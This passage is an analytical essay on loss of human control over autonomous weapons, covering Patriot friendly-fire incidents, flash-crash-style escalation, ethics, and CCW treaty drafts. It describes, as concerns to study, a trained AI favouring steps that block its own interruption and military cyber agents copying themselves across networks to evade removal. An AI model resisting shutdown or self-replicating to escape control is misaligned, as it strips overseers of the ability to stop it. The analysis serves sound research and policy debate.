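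John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. When a missile track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it, so the order had the effect of a command to shoot. Radar interference had produced a false track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

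These accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to order the launch. They are easier to reconcile on the false track, because *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could generate the track of a missile that did not exist. In that case, the second battery's report confirmed nothing, because the same interference produced both reports. Suppose each radar wrongly reports a missile once in 100 cases. Both will be wrong together once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if a single cause is behind both radars' errors. An operator who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will underestimate the chance that both radars are wrong by a factor of 100.

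Hawley's version of events also supports Perrow's argument. Commanders added the standby step to prevent another accident, but it combined with the automatic mode to help cause one.

### What the inquiries blamed

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American commanders attributed the Tornado's loss to its failed identification equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told parliament that no single cause was to blame. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the "ready" order, while the Washington Post reported that the military decided against any discipline. Both accounts may be true, since a higher headquarters can reject a board's recommendation.

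The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. It blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortfalls. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly. Air defence units could not share information well enough, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Army also operated Patriot largely automatically, as it would need to under heavy missile attack, even though this war had more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

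Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. In two million observations, a system that made a fatal mistake only once in a million would still shoot down two aircraft on average. Friendly fire looks much more common as a share of Patriot's launches. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put it at 18% of engagements and called the rate unacceptable.

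The board's third criticism had a long history. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a defender could tolerate very high risks. Patriot works lower down, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But that mode appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army came to rely on it while reducing its crews' training and experience.

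Normal accident theory explains part of this. The system was complex, the crews had very little time, and the false missile track would have been hard to foresee. But the friend-or-foe equipment had already failed in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper about the dangers of relying on such automation. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

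Another explanation, from *Machine Failing*, is that developers of military software hear from its users too late. Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, left most testing and feedback until development was nearly complete, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Soldiers then had to work around the remaining problems.

The Army did not want to shoot down allied aircraft, but it went to war with weaknesses that its own tests and specialists had revealed, so the losses look more like an accepted risk than a surprise. What a state wants therefore matters, because one that wanted control badly enough could have paid for better identification equipment and longer training. Over about twenty years, however, designers, trainers, procurement officials and commanders made the decisions that led to the accidents, and none of them had to decide whether the whole arrangement was safe.

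### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Patriot incidents involved one coalition's machines, whereas the feared *flash war* would involve machines on opposing sides reacting to each other faster than people can follow. The name comes from the "flash crash" on the American stock market.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a trader set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect an existing investment. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose own programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, then began quickly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the 9% rule meant the program could sell faster even though there were few real buyers.

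Two American financial regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 futures contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. A volume of 27,000 would allow a program set to sell 9% of trading volume to sell another 2,430 contracts. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

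The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, according to extracts from the report published in Mother Jones (2010). The exchange's software then paused trading in it for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Regulators soon added *circuit breakers* for individual shares, which pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

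As far as these accounts show, each program followed its rule without malfunctioning, and the crash came from how the rules interacted.

### From a market to a border

An article in Foreign Policy (2018) warned that battlefields have no such fail-safes. In an invented example of how a flash war might start, two hostile states each have an automatic border defence that launches 1.2 drones for every drone it detects from the other side. One of them launches five drones because of a false alarm, and each response takes three seconds. In the minute an officer might need to understand the first alarm, there are 20 responses, the latest consists of about 190 drones, and a battle is under way.

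Neither state could have discovered the danger by testing its own system alone. If one side launches *a* drones for each it detects and the other launches *b*, one response from each side multiplies the number of drones by *a* × *b*. The exchange grows if this product is greater than 1 and dies away if it is less. A state that launches 1.2 drones for each it detects is safe against a rival that launches 0.8, since the product is 0.96, but not against a rival that also launches 1.2.

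A stock exchange can stop this kind of spiral because it has the authority to halt all traders at once, so no trader loses by stopping first. Enemy states have no such authority above them. A state that pauses while its rival continues may lose its aircraft or radars, and it may doubt that a pause by the other side is genuine. Deaths from a mistaken exchange of fire are also irreversible, while a market can recover its losses within the hour.

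A state can limit escalation without its enemy's agreement. Suppose one of the two states forbids its system to launch more than 20 drones in any response until an officer approves. The rival's system will then answer with at most 24, and the exchange stops growing even if the rival has set no limit. But if the rival has really sent 200 drones, the cautious state will have answered with only 20. The limit protects against a false alarm but weakens the defence against a real attack. CNAS's paper also recommends that the United States work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and common plans for accidents, so that each side is more likely to recognise the other's mistakes.

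The flash crash shows that programs can produce in minutes a result that none of their owners wanted, but it is weak evidence of how likely this is between armies. Trading programs are built to trade with each other and do so all day, while the automatic defences of hostile states rarely have anything to react to in peacetime. The comparison will become closer as armed forces let more of their defences fire without human approval. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which denies that there is an AI arms race, still counts faster warfare and loss of human control among the risks of military competition in AI.

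### What AI researchers mean by loss of control

In AI research, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. The most extreme version is a takeover by a very capable system whose goals conflict with human ones. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most writers never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, whoever is in control needs four things:

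1. the ability to set goals and to change them later;
2. a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening;
3. enough power, time and reach to deal with whatever gets in the way;
4. parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

The Tornado's loss involved failures of the last three. The battery's sensors and computer misidentified the aircraft, the crew had only a minute, and a rule meant to protect the battery worked against the coalition's aim of protecting its aircraft. The mines that Iran reportedly lost track of are another example.

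On this definition, people can lose control even if no machine gains it, and the system involved can be far less capable than a superintelligence. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The Patriot crews lost control of particular engagements, but the coalition's commanders kept control of the air campaign. The commanders used that control after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence.

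The definition is too broad to settle whether a weapon is under control, because an army can lose a battle, and so fail to achieve its goal, even if all its weapons worked as directed. It is more useful to ask whether the people responsible for a weapon can predict, limit and stop what it does. The four requirements help explain why they can't.

AI researchers worry most about systems that learn and pursue goals. Engineers can give such a system a result to achieve and let it find the steps. If it learned its methods by trial and error, nobody wrote down the rules it follows, so an inspector can't simply read them. Unlike a mine or a missile, it may also find another way to achieve the result when it meets an obstacle, and an operator who wants to switch it off is an obstacle. For example, a system trained to keep an enemy's radars out of action will score worse if someone turns it off halfway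 through. If the training rewarded only results, the system could therefore favour steps that make interruption harder, without any malice or fear of death. Designers can try to prevent this by rewarding it for accepting interruption, but they would need good evidence that it would still do so in situations the training did not cover.

### Military software that could copy itself

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think that a weapon beyond human control is most dangerous as software. They describe agents that would plan and carry out cyber operations entirely by themselves. A robot tank that escapes human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they compare it to an industrial accident. A cyber agent needs none of these. If it spread copies of itself across many networks, defenders would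 have to find every copy, because any that survived could replace the ones removed. Designers might build in this ability to help the agent survive a counter-attack, or the agent might start copying itself because doing so helped it complete its task.

Dubber and Lazar think states have motives to build such agents. A state could use them to coerce another country by threatening its electricity or water, and a small state without nuclear weapons might want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates if an enemy destroys its government. Competition could push states to release these agents before testing them fully.

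One objection is that AI agents are too fragile to operate for long without human help, especially against an enemy who feeds them misleading information. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier for an agent to interpret than a battlefield, because data travels in standard, labelled formats. Even simple malware that cannot adapt has spread around the world. Another objection is that large AI models would be noticed when they copied themselves. Dubber and Lazar answer that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from company networks without being detected in time. They accept that a model spread over distant computers would suffer from delays and poor connections, but consider these engineering problems.

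Their replies show that no single obstacle is decisive, but an escaped agent would have to overcome all of them together while defenders hunted it. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. At the time, agents were weakest at completing a whole operation. The objection that they are too fragile becomes weaker as they improve at long tasks, but the need for suitable hardware and fast connections may constrain them for longer.

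### Testing, narrow tasks and fuel

Defenders of military autonomy can reasonably reply that armed forces test their weapons and give them narrow tasks, and that a drone that goes astray soon runs out of fuel. On this view, people may lose control of an engagement, but they can still contain the weapon.

The Patriot incidents partly support that defence. The system had a narrow task, and its mistakes in the 2003 war killed three people. Commanders could contain it, since the Air Force's restriction ended Patriot launches in that war, but they did so by giving up much of its use. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. This did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

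Testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. In the 1991 Gulf War a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. *Machine Failing* recounts that specialists already knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long. A test in which someone restarted the computer every morning would not have revealed the fault.

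Closer contact between programmers and users can shorten the delay. While the United States was evacuating more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 2021, the Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, repaired its flight-planning program. Errors in scheduling aircraft are much easier to correct than errors in firing missiles, though, because a planner who spots one can usually change the schedule before anyone takes off.

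Simpler designs would give testers fewer interactions to consider. In a 2024 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Nancy Leveson, an expert on software-related accidents, doubted that the Pentagon was willing to remove unnecessary complexity from its most crucial nuclear systems. She also thought that major losses come as much from poor management as from technical flaws, so a well-designed weapon in a badly run organisation could still cause an accident.

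A weapon system with a narrow task can still cause a large accident. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after the plane appeared on its radar. The ship's Aegis combat system may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American military aircraft landing far away. Crew members who looked up the old number would then have seen data for a descending plane. Aegis was only supposed to track aircraft and help the crew defend the ship, but the mistake killed another country's civilians. If a similar error killed people from a nuclear-armed state during a crisis, the missile's limited range and fuel would not limit that state's response.

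Physical limits also don't contain software. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend separating critical networks from one another, keeping paper records, and making sure staff can run water and power systems by hand. These measures would let people keep water and power running while they looked for an escaped cyber agent, but would not restore anyone's control over it.

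## Is loss of control the core concern?

Anyone who treats loss of control as the core concern about autonomous weapons has to account for deliberate killing as well as accidents. In 2003 Patriot crews killed three allied airmen by mistake, but a government could also use accurate, reliable drones to murder its opponents without losing control of them.

People who call loss of control the core concern may mean that a weapon nobody can predict, limit or stop would do more harm than any weapon that works as intended (the *worst-danger thesis*). Or they may mean that the other main objections arise from loss of control, so keeping control would also answer them (the *root thesis*).

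### Who holds which thesis

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes close to treating loss of control as the root concern. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it traces its humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns to the loss of human control and judgement in decisions over life and death. These concerns include harm to civilians and combatants, escalation, and the difficulty of obeying the law. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting with independent experts, likewise put "anxiety about the loss of human control" at the centre of the ethical debate.

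The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and also those that target people, however predictable they are. Only the first ban is plainly about control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed both bans in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, along with rules to ensure human control over all other autonomous weapons. If every objection were about control, a rule requiring enough of it should make a separate ban on targeting people unnecessary. The ICRC could answer that no realistic amount of control is enough when the targets are people, who may surrender or be wounded moments before a strike.

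Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) includes loss of control in its definition of "fully autonomous weapons", which are those that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. This category is much wider than the Dutch one. Human Rights Watch argues that such weapons are dangerous however an army uses them, because people no longer make the decision to fire.

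The AI researchers' *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, July 2015) is harder to classify, because it calls for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control" but argues for the ban mainly on other grounds. It warns of an arms race that would make these weapons as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov rifle, and predicts that they would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. A dictator who subdues a population with drones still controls them, so this danger doesn't depend on loss of control.

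Fewer writers argue that loss of control is the worst danger. Dubber and Lazar take a similar view of military software that copies itself. Christof Heyns, who had called for a moratorium in 2013 as a UN expert, was concerned about a more gradual loss of control. He wrote in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* that the main worry was less any single attack than humanity losing control of algorithmic targeting in war as a whole and noticing too late.

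### Lawful judgement

Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could reliably tell civilians from fighters, or judge when harm to civilians would be excessive. A soldier who wonders whether a man is surrendering can read his face, posture and tone of voice. The legal test for excessive harm is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have attacked, and no programmer can foresee every situation in which that test will apply.

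The ICRC starts from the commander's duties. Because the weapon picks the target, its user has to judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. That judgement is manageable for military radars and warships, which are lawful targets by their nature. But a school is a lawful target only while an armed force is using it for military purposes, and a sensor that matches shapes will not detect that the soldiers have left.

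These two arguments depend on control to different degrees. The argument about faces and voices concerns what machines can do, so a better machine would weaken it without giving anyone more control. The ICRC's argument would still apply to a better machine because, in its view, the law requires people to make these judgements themselves.

Even if a well-informed person could direct or halt every strike, that person might still judge badly or not care. Such control would prevent unintended unlawful attacks, but not those that someone ordered. Heyns, who wanted to keep people in charge, called human compliance with the law of armed conflict "appallingly low".

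### Someone to blame

A crime usually requires a guilty mind as well as an act, and a machine has no mind. A commander who releases a weapon to kill civilians is plainly responsible. In other cases prosecutors might turn to *command responsibility*, under which superiors are responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch doubts that this would work if the commander could not foresee what the weapon would do or could not stop it in time. Heyns says that people can be held responsible only for what they had some control over.

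Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law already has the categories it needs, criminal intent and criminal negligence. Those categories fit a commander who releases a weapon knowing that it is erratic, because the release itself is the wrongful act, but they fit poorly when a weapon that tested well kills a family despite the commander's care. A bomb with a faulty fin raises the same difficulty, but courts could face it much more often if weapons choose their own targets.

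A government could agree to pay for every wrongful death without anyone having to prove fault. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation is different from blame, which condemns the act and may deter the next one. Only the blame part of the objection about responsibility therefore depends on control, because a state can owe money for something it could not control, but it is hard to blame an officer for it.

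Perfect control would always let investigators find the person who decided, but it would not guarantee a trial. Victims of ordinary bombs also face the obstacles to civil lawsuits that Human Rights Watch describes, such as the immunity of governments and their contractors and the cost of expert witnesses. Heyns adds that the people who judge soldiers are mostly other soldiers, who tend to sympathise with them.

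### Dignity

The objection from dignity applies even when the target is an enemy fighter whom the law allows soldiers to kill. Heyns argues that someone must consider whether killing is necessary in the case at hand. Programmers and commanders who set up an autonomous weapon decide in advance, when they know the targets only as a category. He compares this to a mandatory death sentence, which prevents a judge from considering the individual. He also cites a German law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner to be shot down. The Constitutional Court overturned the law in 2006, partly because of the dignity of the people on board.

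A person can also choose not to kill when the law permits it. In December 1943 Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot, caught up with a crippled American B-17 bomber. He could have shot it down and earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety. A machine that attacks whatever the law allows would remove that possibility, and Heyns thinks people would live with less hope if they knew it was gone.

This argument's weakness is that it seems to condemn much of ordinary warfare. Gunners who shell a wood have not considered any of the people in it, and those people cannot appeal to the gunners' mercy. Heyns concedes that many targets have no real chance to make such an appeal, but answers that war has not so far excluded the hope completely. He also requires deliberation only somewhere in the decision that leads to the attack, not before every shot. But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon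 has deliberated somewhere too, so the difference from the gunners is one of degree, and it grows with the time and distance between the decision and the death.

Even perfect control of a weapon might not answer the objection that a person must consider the people it kills. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to kill every man carrying a rifle in a certain valley, and it does exactly that. The commander could have stopped it at any moment, but nobody thought about any of the men.

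### Two meanings of control

Heyns gives the clearest statement of the view that loss of control is the core concern. He writes that when people have meaningful control over a weapon and it targets properly, the concerns about life and dignity "do not arise", and there may even be a duty to use it.

That conclusion is strong partly because of how meaningful control is defined. In 2018 the ICRC defined it as the type and degree of control that preserves human agency and upholds moral responsibility. Meaningful control therefore answers the objections about agency and responsibility by definition, but a weapons designer told to provide it would not learn what type or degree of control is needed.

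The root thesis is more informative if control has a meaning of its own, and there are two obvious candidates. One is *command*, meaning that the weapon does what its user wants and stops when the user says so. The other is *judgement in each attack*, which Article 36's *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts* describes as legal decision-making and moral reasoning by human beings for each attack. Command is enough for investigators to identify someone responsible. Only judgement in each attack also satisfies the objection from dignity, and it does more to make lawful decisions possible, but armies have much more reason to want command.

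### The weapon that obeys

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong concern. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he calls the campaigners' focus on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. When he spoke as an expert at the CCW talks in Geneva in 2015, he tried to appeal to governments' self-interest, because he expected appeals to morality and honour to fail with governments that distrusted each other's.

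His argument is about how many drones one person could launch. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range, and a shipping container might hold a million of them. Each rifle needs someone to fire it, but these drones don't need pilots, so one person could launch them all at once. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls this property *scalability*, meaning that an attacker can do more damage simply by having more of the weapon.

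Autonomous weapons would also be selective. Russell imagines a swarm that kills every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group, and leaves the buildings standing. A nuclear attack crosses a clear threshold, but drone killings could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without reaching a point where other states felt bound to respond. He concludes that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction. Robotic tanks worry him less because, as he told Breaking Defense in 2019, a new tank costs around $9 million and there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city.

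The drones in this scenario kill the people they were sent to kill, so the harm doesn't require a malfunction. An abort link would help only if the person controlling it wanted to stop the attack.

Human Rights Watch also worries that rulers could replace their soldiers with machines that never refuse an order. Soldiers' consent is an unreliable safeguard, since armies have carried out many massacres. But soldiers have sometimes brought down a government by refusing orders, and a ruler who depends on them must keep thousands of people willing to obey.

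Russell calls part of his scenario speculative, and it has critics. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, political theorist Alex Leveringhaus doubted that small anti-personnel weapons are on a par with weapons of mass destruction, and pointed out that any weapon can be abused. That is true, but abusing most weapons takes more accomplices. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that people were already working on countermeasures and would invest more as the threat grew. Countermeasures might keep a well-defended capital fairly safe, but a village attacked by its own government's drones would have nobody to provide them.

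Russell saw mass production as the main barrier. Ukraine's huge drone orders suggest that this barrier is now lower, though those drones are not the tiny hunters he describes.

His argument weakens the root thesis if control means command, because a mass murderer needs command, but less so if control means human judgement in each attack. If a person had to think for one minute about every killing, a million killings would take about 16,700 hours. A hundred operators working eight hours a day would need three weeks, and about 2,100 could finish in a day. The ruler would again depend on the consent of many people, any of whom might refuse, talk or defect. A ruler might still find two thousand willing operators, so the requirement would make the crime slower and harder to hide without ruling it out. It would also work only if the ruler obeyed it or could not easily remove it from the software.

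### Four weapons compared

Four hypothetical weapons attack people and choose their individual targets. An *obedient* weapon attacks only what its user intended when giving the order. A *stoppable* weapon has a working link to a user who has enough time and information to stop it.

| Weapon | Unlawful judgement | Nobody to blame | Dignity | Deaths nobody wanted | Mass killing on orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
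| Obedient and stoppable | Only if the user judges badly | No | Yes, unless a person considers each target | No | Yes |
| Obedient but unstoppable | Also if things change after launch | Rarely | Yes | Some, if things change after launch | Yes |
| Unpredictable but stoppable | Yes, unless the user steps in | Sometimes | Yes, unless a person considers each target | Some | Yes, but less precisely |
| Unpredictable and unstoppable | Yes | Often | Yes | Many | Yes, but less precisely |

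Loss of control makes four of the five objections worse. The exception is mass killing on orders, because an obedient weapon is more useful to a murderer than an unpredictable one. Even so, a murderer who does not mind extra deaths can tolerate a lot of error. Russell notes that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for many military purposes, and that a user who wants more certainty can send three. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

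The weapon that follows its orders but can't be stopped after launch is the one most like the Harpy. Most of its problems depend on how long it searches for a target, because after a day it may still be carrying out an order that its user would no longer give.

An unpredictable weapon with a stop button may be worse than the table suggests. The army can blame the operator for every death he failed to prevent, whether or not he had a fair chance to prevent it, so investigators may end up blaming the wrong person.

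### If the machine does better

Some people think control is the wrong focus because what matters is how many people die unlawfully. The best-known is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Machines do not shoot from fear, exhaustion or revenge, and Heyns reports the argument that autonomous weapons could save civilians and reduce collateral damage if they targeted better than soldiers do. Arkin defends their development and use under certain circumstances on that basis.

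Heyns gives an example that helps Arkin's case. A soldier meets a stranger who may or may not be a fighter and, being afraid, fires at once. A robot could move closer and wait until the stranger shot at it, because losing a robot matters far less than losing a soldier. Over many such encounters, this restraint might save a large number of lives. Heyns also accepts that it is fair to compare robots with what people actually do in the same situation. He suggests a kind of Turing test, in which experts look at the outcomes of attacks and try to tell which attacks a machine carried out.

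If machines passed that test, banning them would lead to more deaths. Heyns accepts this and would still prohibit weapons without meaningful human control. He argues that human rights law forbids torture even if it would save people in a particular case, and that people may likewise refuse to let machines decide who dies. The analogy is too weak to support his conclusion. Torture wrongs the prisoner whatever good comes of it, whereas an enemy fighter whom a machine kills lawfully would often have been killed by a soldier anyway. Dignity is also a strange justification for the deaths of civilians whom the better machine would have spared.

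Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also restrain soldiers, who may spare someone out of pity, and that a machine without fear would have no compassion either. It also rejects the idea of an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against moral rules before the weapon fired. It thinks that engineers are extremely unlikely ever to build one, and that a machine following such rules still could not be at fault for what it did. The point about fault is less likely to be proved wrong than the doubt about engineering, but it will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

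Russell's reply does answer Arkin's argument about deaths. The claim that autonomous weapons protect civilians depends on armies using them in the same places and about as often as piloted drones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army makes 100 strikes a year and kills an average of 0.4 civilians per strike, or 40 in all. A better weapon halves the average to 0.2, but the army now makes 400 strikes a year because the weapon is cheap and risks no soldiers. The army then kills 80 civilians a year, even though each strike kills fewer on average.

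The Future of Life Institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) points out that weapons that become better at telling people apart may comply better with the law but also become better tools for genocide. Arkin's test measures how well a weapon carries out a lawful order, so it does not cover cases where the order is a crime.

People who care only about results still need some control. A commander who picks a weapon for its good record assumes it will behave in the next battle as it did in earlier ones, which is reasonable only if the weapon is predictable and is used in conditions like those of its tests. The real disagreement is whether control matters only because it reduces unlawful deaths, or also because a person ought to decide when someone dies. People on both sides can agree on many practical rules without settling this. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general,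 the ICRC said that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the text does not explicitly require it.

### How much of the thesis survives

Loss of control is not the worst danger from autonomous weapons in general. A munition that goes astray has fuel for an hour or a day and explosive for one attack, while a government with a million munitions that work as intended can choose how many people to kill. Loss of control is more plausibly the worst danger with self-copying software and anything connected to nuclear forces, where one failure could spread far beyond the weapon. Nobody has the figures to rank these dangers, since that would require knowing how many governments would order a massacre and how often machines will fail.

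The thesis that loss of control is the root concern holds in a narrower form. For armed forces that mean to obey the law, loss of control causes much of what is wrong with autonomous weapons. People no longer judge each attack, blame is hard to assign, and people die whom nobody meant to kill. Command over the weapon solves part of this, and having a person judge each attack solves most of the rest. But when a government intends to commit a crime, better command makes the weapon more dangerous. The two Dutch bodies may be right that no state wants a weapon beyond its control, but the same self-interest gives every state, including one that plans a crime, a reason to want a weapon that reliably follows orders.

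## What have states agreed to rule out?

If no state wants a weapon beyond its control, a treaty against such weapons should be easy to agree on, because no state has to give anything up. For the same reason, the treaty may achieve very little. A government could sign a ban on machines that set their own military objectives and keep buying munitions that nobody can call back after launch.

This *empty-ban objection* applies especially to the CCW. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a state that owns a weapon, or expects to want one, can keep it out of any prohibition. If each party independently had only a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance that nobody objected would be 28%. Governments consult their allies and watch their rivals, so their decisions are not independent and the figure is not a forecast, but the consensus rule clearly favours bans on weapons that nobody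 has.

The Harpy, which nobody can recall after launch, is again a useful test of what each proposal would forbid, because armies already own it.

### China's five characteristics

In a position paper for the GGE's session of April 2018, China proposed that the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) should cover weapons with at least these characteristics:

1. lethality, meaning a payload large enough to kill;
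2. autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole process of carrying out a task;
3. impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
4. indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
5. evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities in ways people did not expect.

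The paper did not state outright whether a weapon needs all five features to count as a LAWS. One can't be enough, because every rifle would then count on lethality alone. The natural reading is that all five are required, since China presented them as the basic features of a single kind of weapon. China also described the list as open-ended.

On the natural reading, China's definition doesn't cover the Harpy, because the Harpy attacks only certain radars in a certain area and doesn't learn. It is lethal, and nobody can stop it. It probably meets the autonomy condition too, although a lawyer could argue that the "whole process" includes the planning, which people do.

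It is hard to think of a weapon that the definition would include, so a ban based on it would have almost no effect. An army has little use for a machine that kills regardless of target, and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons.

China's 2022 working paper divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The unacceptable ones had the same five characteristics. Acceptable ones could be highly autonomous, but they had to remain under human control, comply with the law, and let people suspend them at any time.

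The Harpy doesn't count as unacceptable, because it lacks two of the required characteristics, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it after launch. The paper could therefore support a nearly meaningless treaty that banned only the unacceptable weapons and let states keep their Harpies. It could also support a rather strict one that permitted only the acceptable weapons, which would make states give up the Harpy and perhaps a good many others.

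### The French and German two tiers

In 2022, France, Germany and five other European states proposed a different division. States would outlaw autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people kept appropriate control, remained accountable, and took steps to reduce the risks.

An officer who launches a Harpy has chosen the area, the time and the type of radar, and answers to a superior for that choice. The weapon isn't *completely* outside human control, so the proposal would regulate it but not ban it. France's own definition of these weapons also excludes the Harpy.

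The objection that the ban is empty is fair against the first tier of this proposal. It is much weaker against the second tier, because those rules would apply to weapons that armies own and use. Whether the rules would change anything depends on what "appropriate" control requires.

The two-tier idea has since become popular with governments and campaigners who disagree about almost all of its details. Stop Killer Robots sees it as common ground and wants negotiations to start from it. But the campaign would also ban weapons that target people, which would make the first tier far larger than the one France and Germany had in mind.

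### The draft of December 2025

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026 as it tried to draft the elements of a possible agreement. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counted if a person had set the parameters of its targets, so the Harpy clearly qualifies.

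States could not agree by consensus to ban everything covered by a definition this wide, and the draft did not contain a complete ban. It prohibited the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that for some other reason could never be used lawfully. It also prohibited attacks on civilians with any LAWS, and the use of LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

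The rule about effects comes closest to a ban on weapons beyond control, and whether an army breaks it depends on where and how it uses the weapon. Flying the weapon for twenty minutes over a front line where only the enemy operates radars would probably be allowed, but flying it for several hours over a city where the enemy moves its radars between apartment blocks might not be.

Most of what states have agreed to restates existing law. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 went no further, reaffirming that a weapon that "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used". Governments would find it hard to object to that rule, but it doesn't specify which weapons they would have to give up. Reaffirming it does make it harder to argue later that the law doesn't apply to machines.

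In the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed *to ensure* that the use and effects of a weapon were lawful. Control was therefore a means to lawful attacks, and the draft did not demand it for its own sake. States "should" ensure it through measures such as these:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
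- safeguards so that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, including by learning as it goes;
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

As in the July 2024 draft, a timer might have satisfied the deactivation measure without any link for recalling the weapon, and the measure was only something states *should* provide.

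The draft's safeguard on mission parameters comes closest to addressing the fully autonomous weapon described in the 2015 Dutch report, a machine that sets its own objective. The safeguard was only a recommended measure, even though no state was thought likely to want such a weapon and it might have been the easiest to prohibit. Such a machine would probably also have broken the draft's rule against effects that nobody can anticipate.

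### Manufacture comes out

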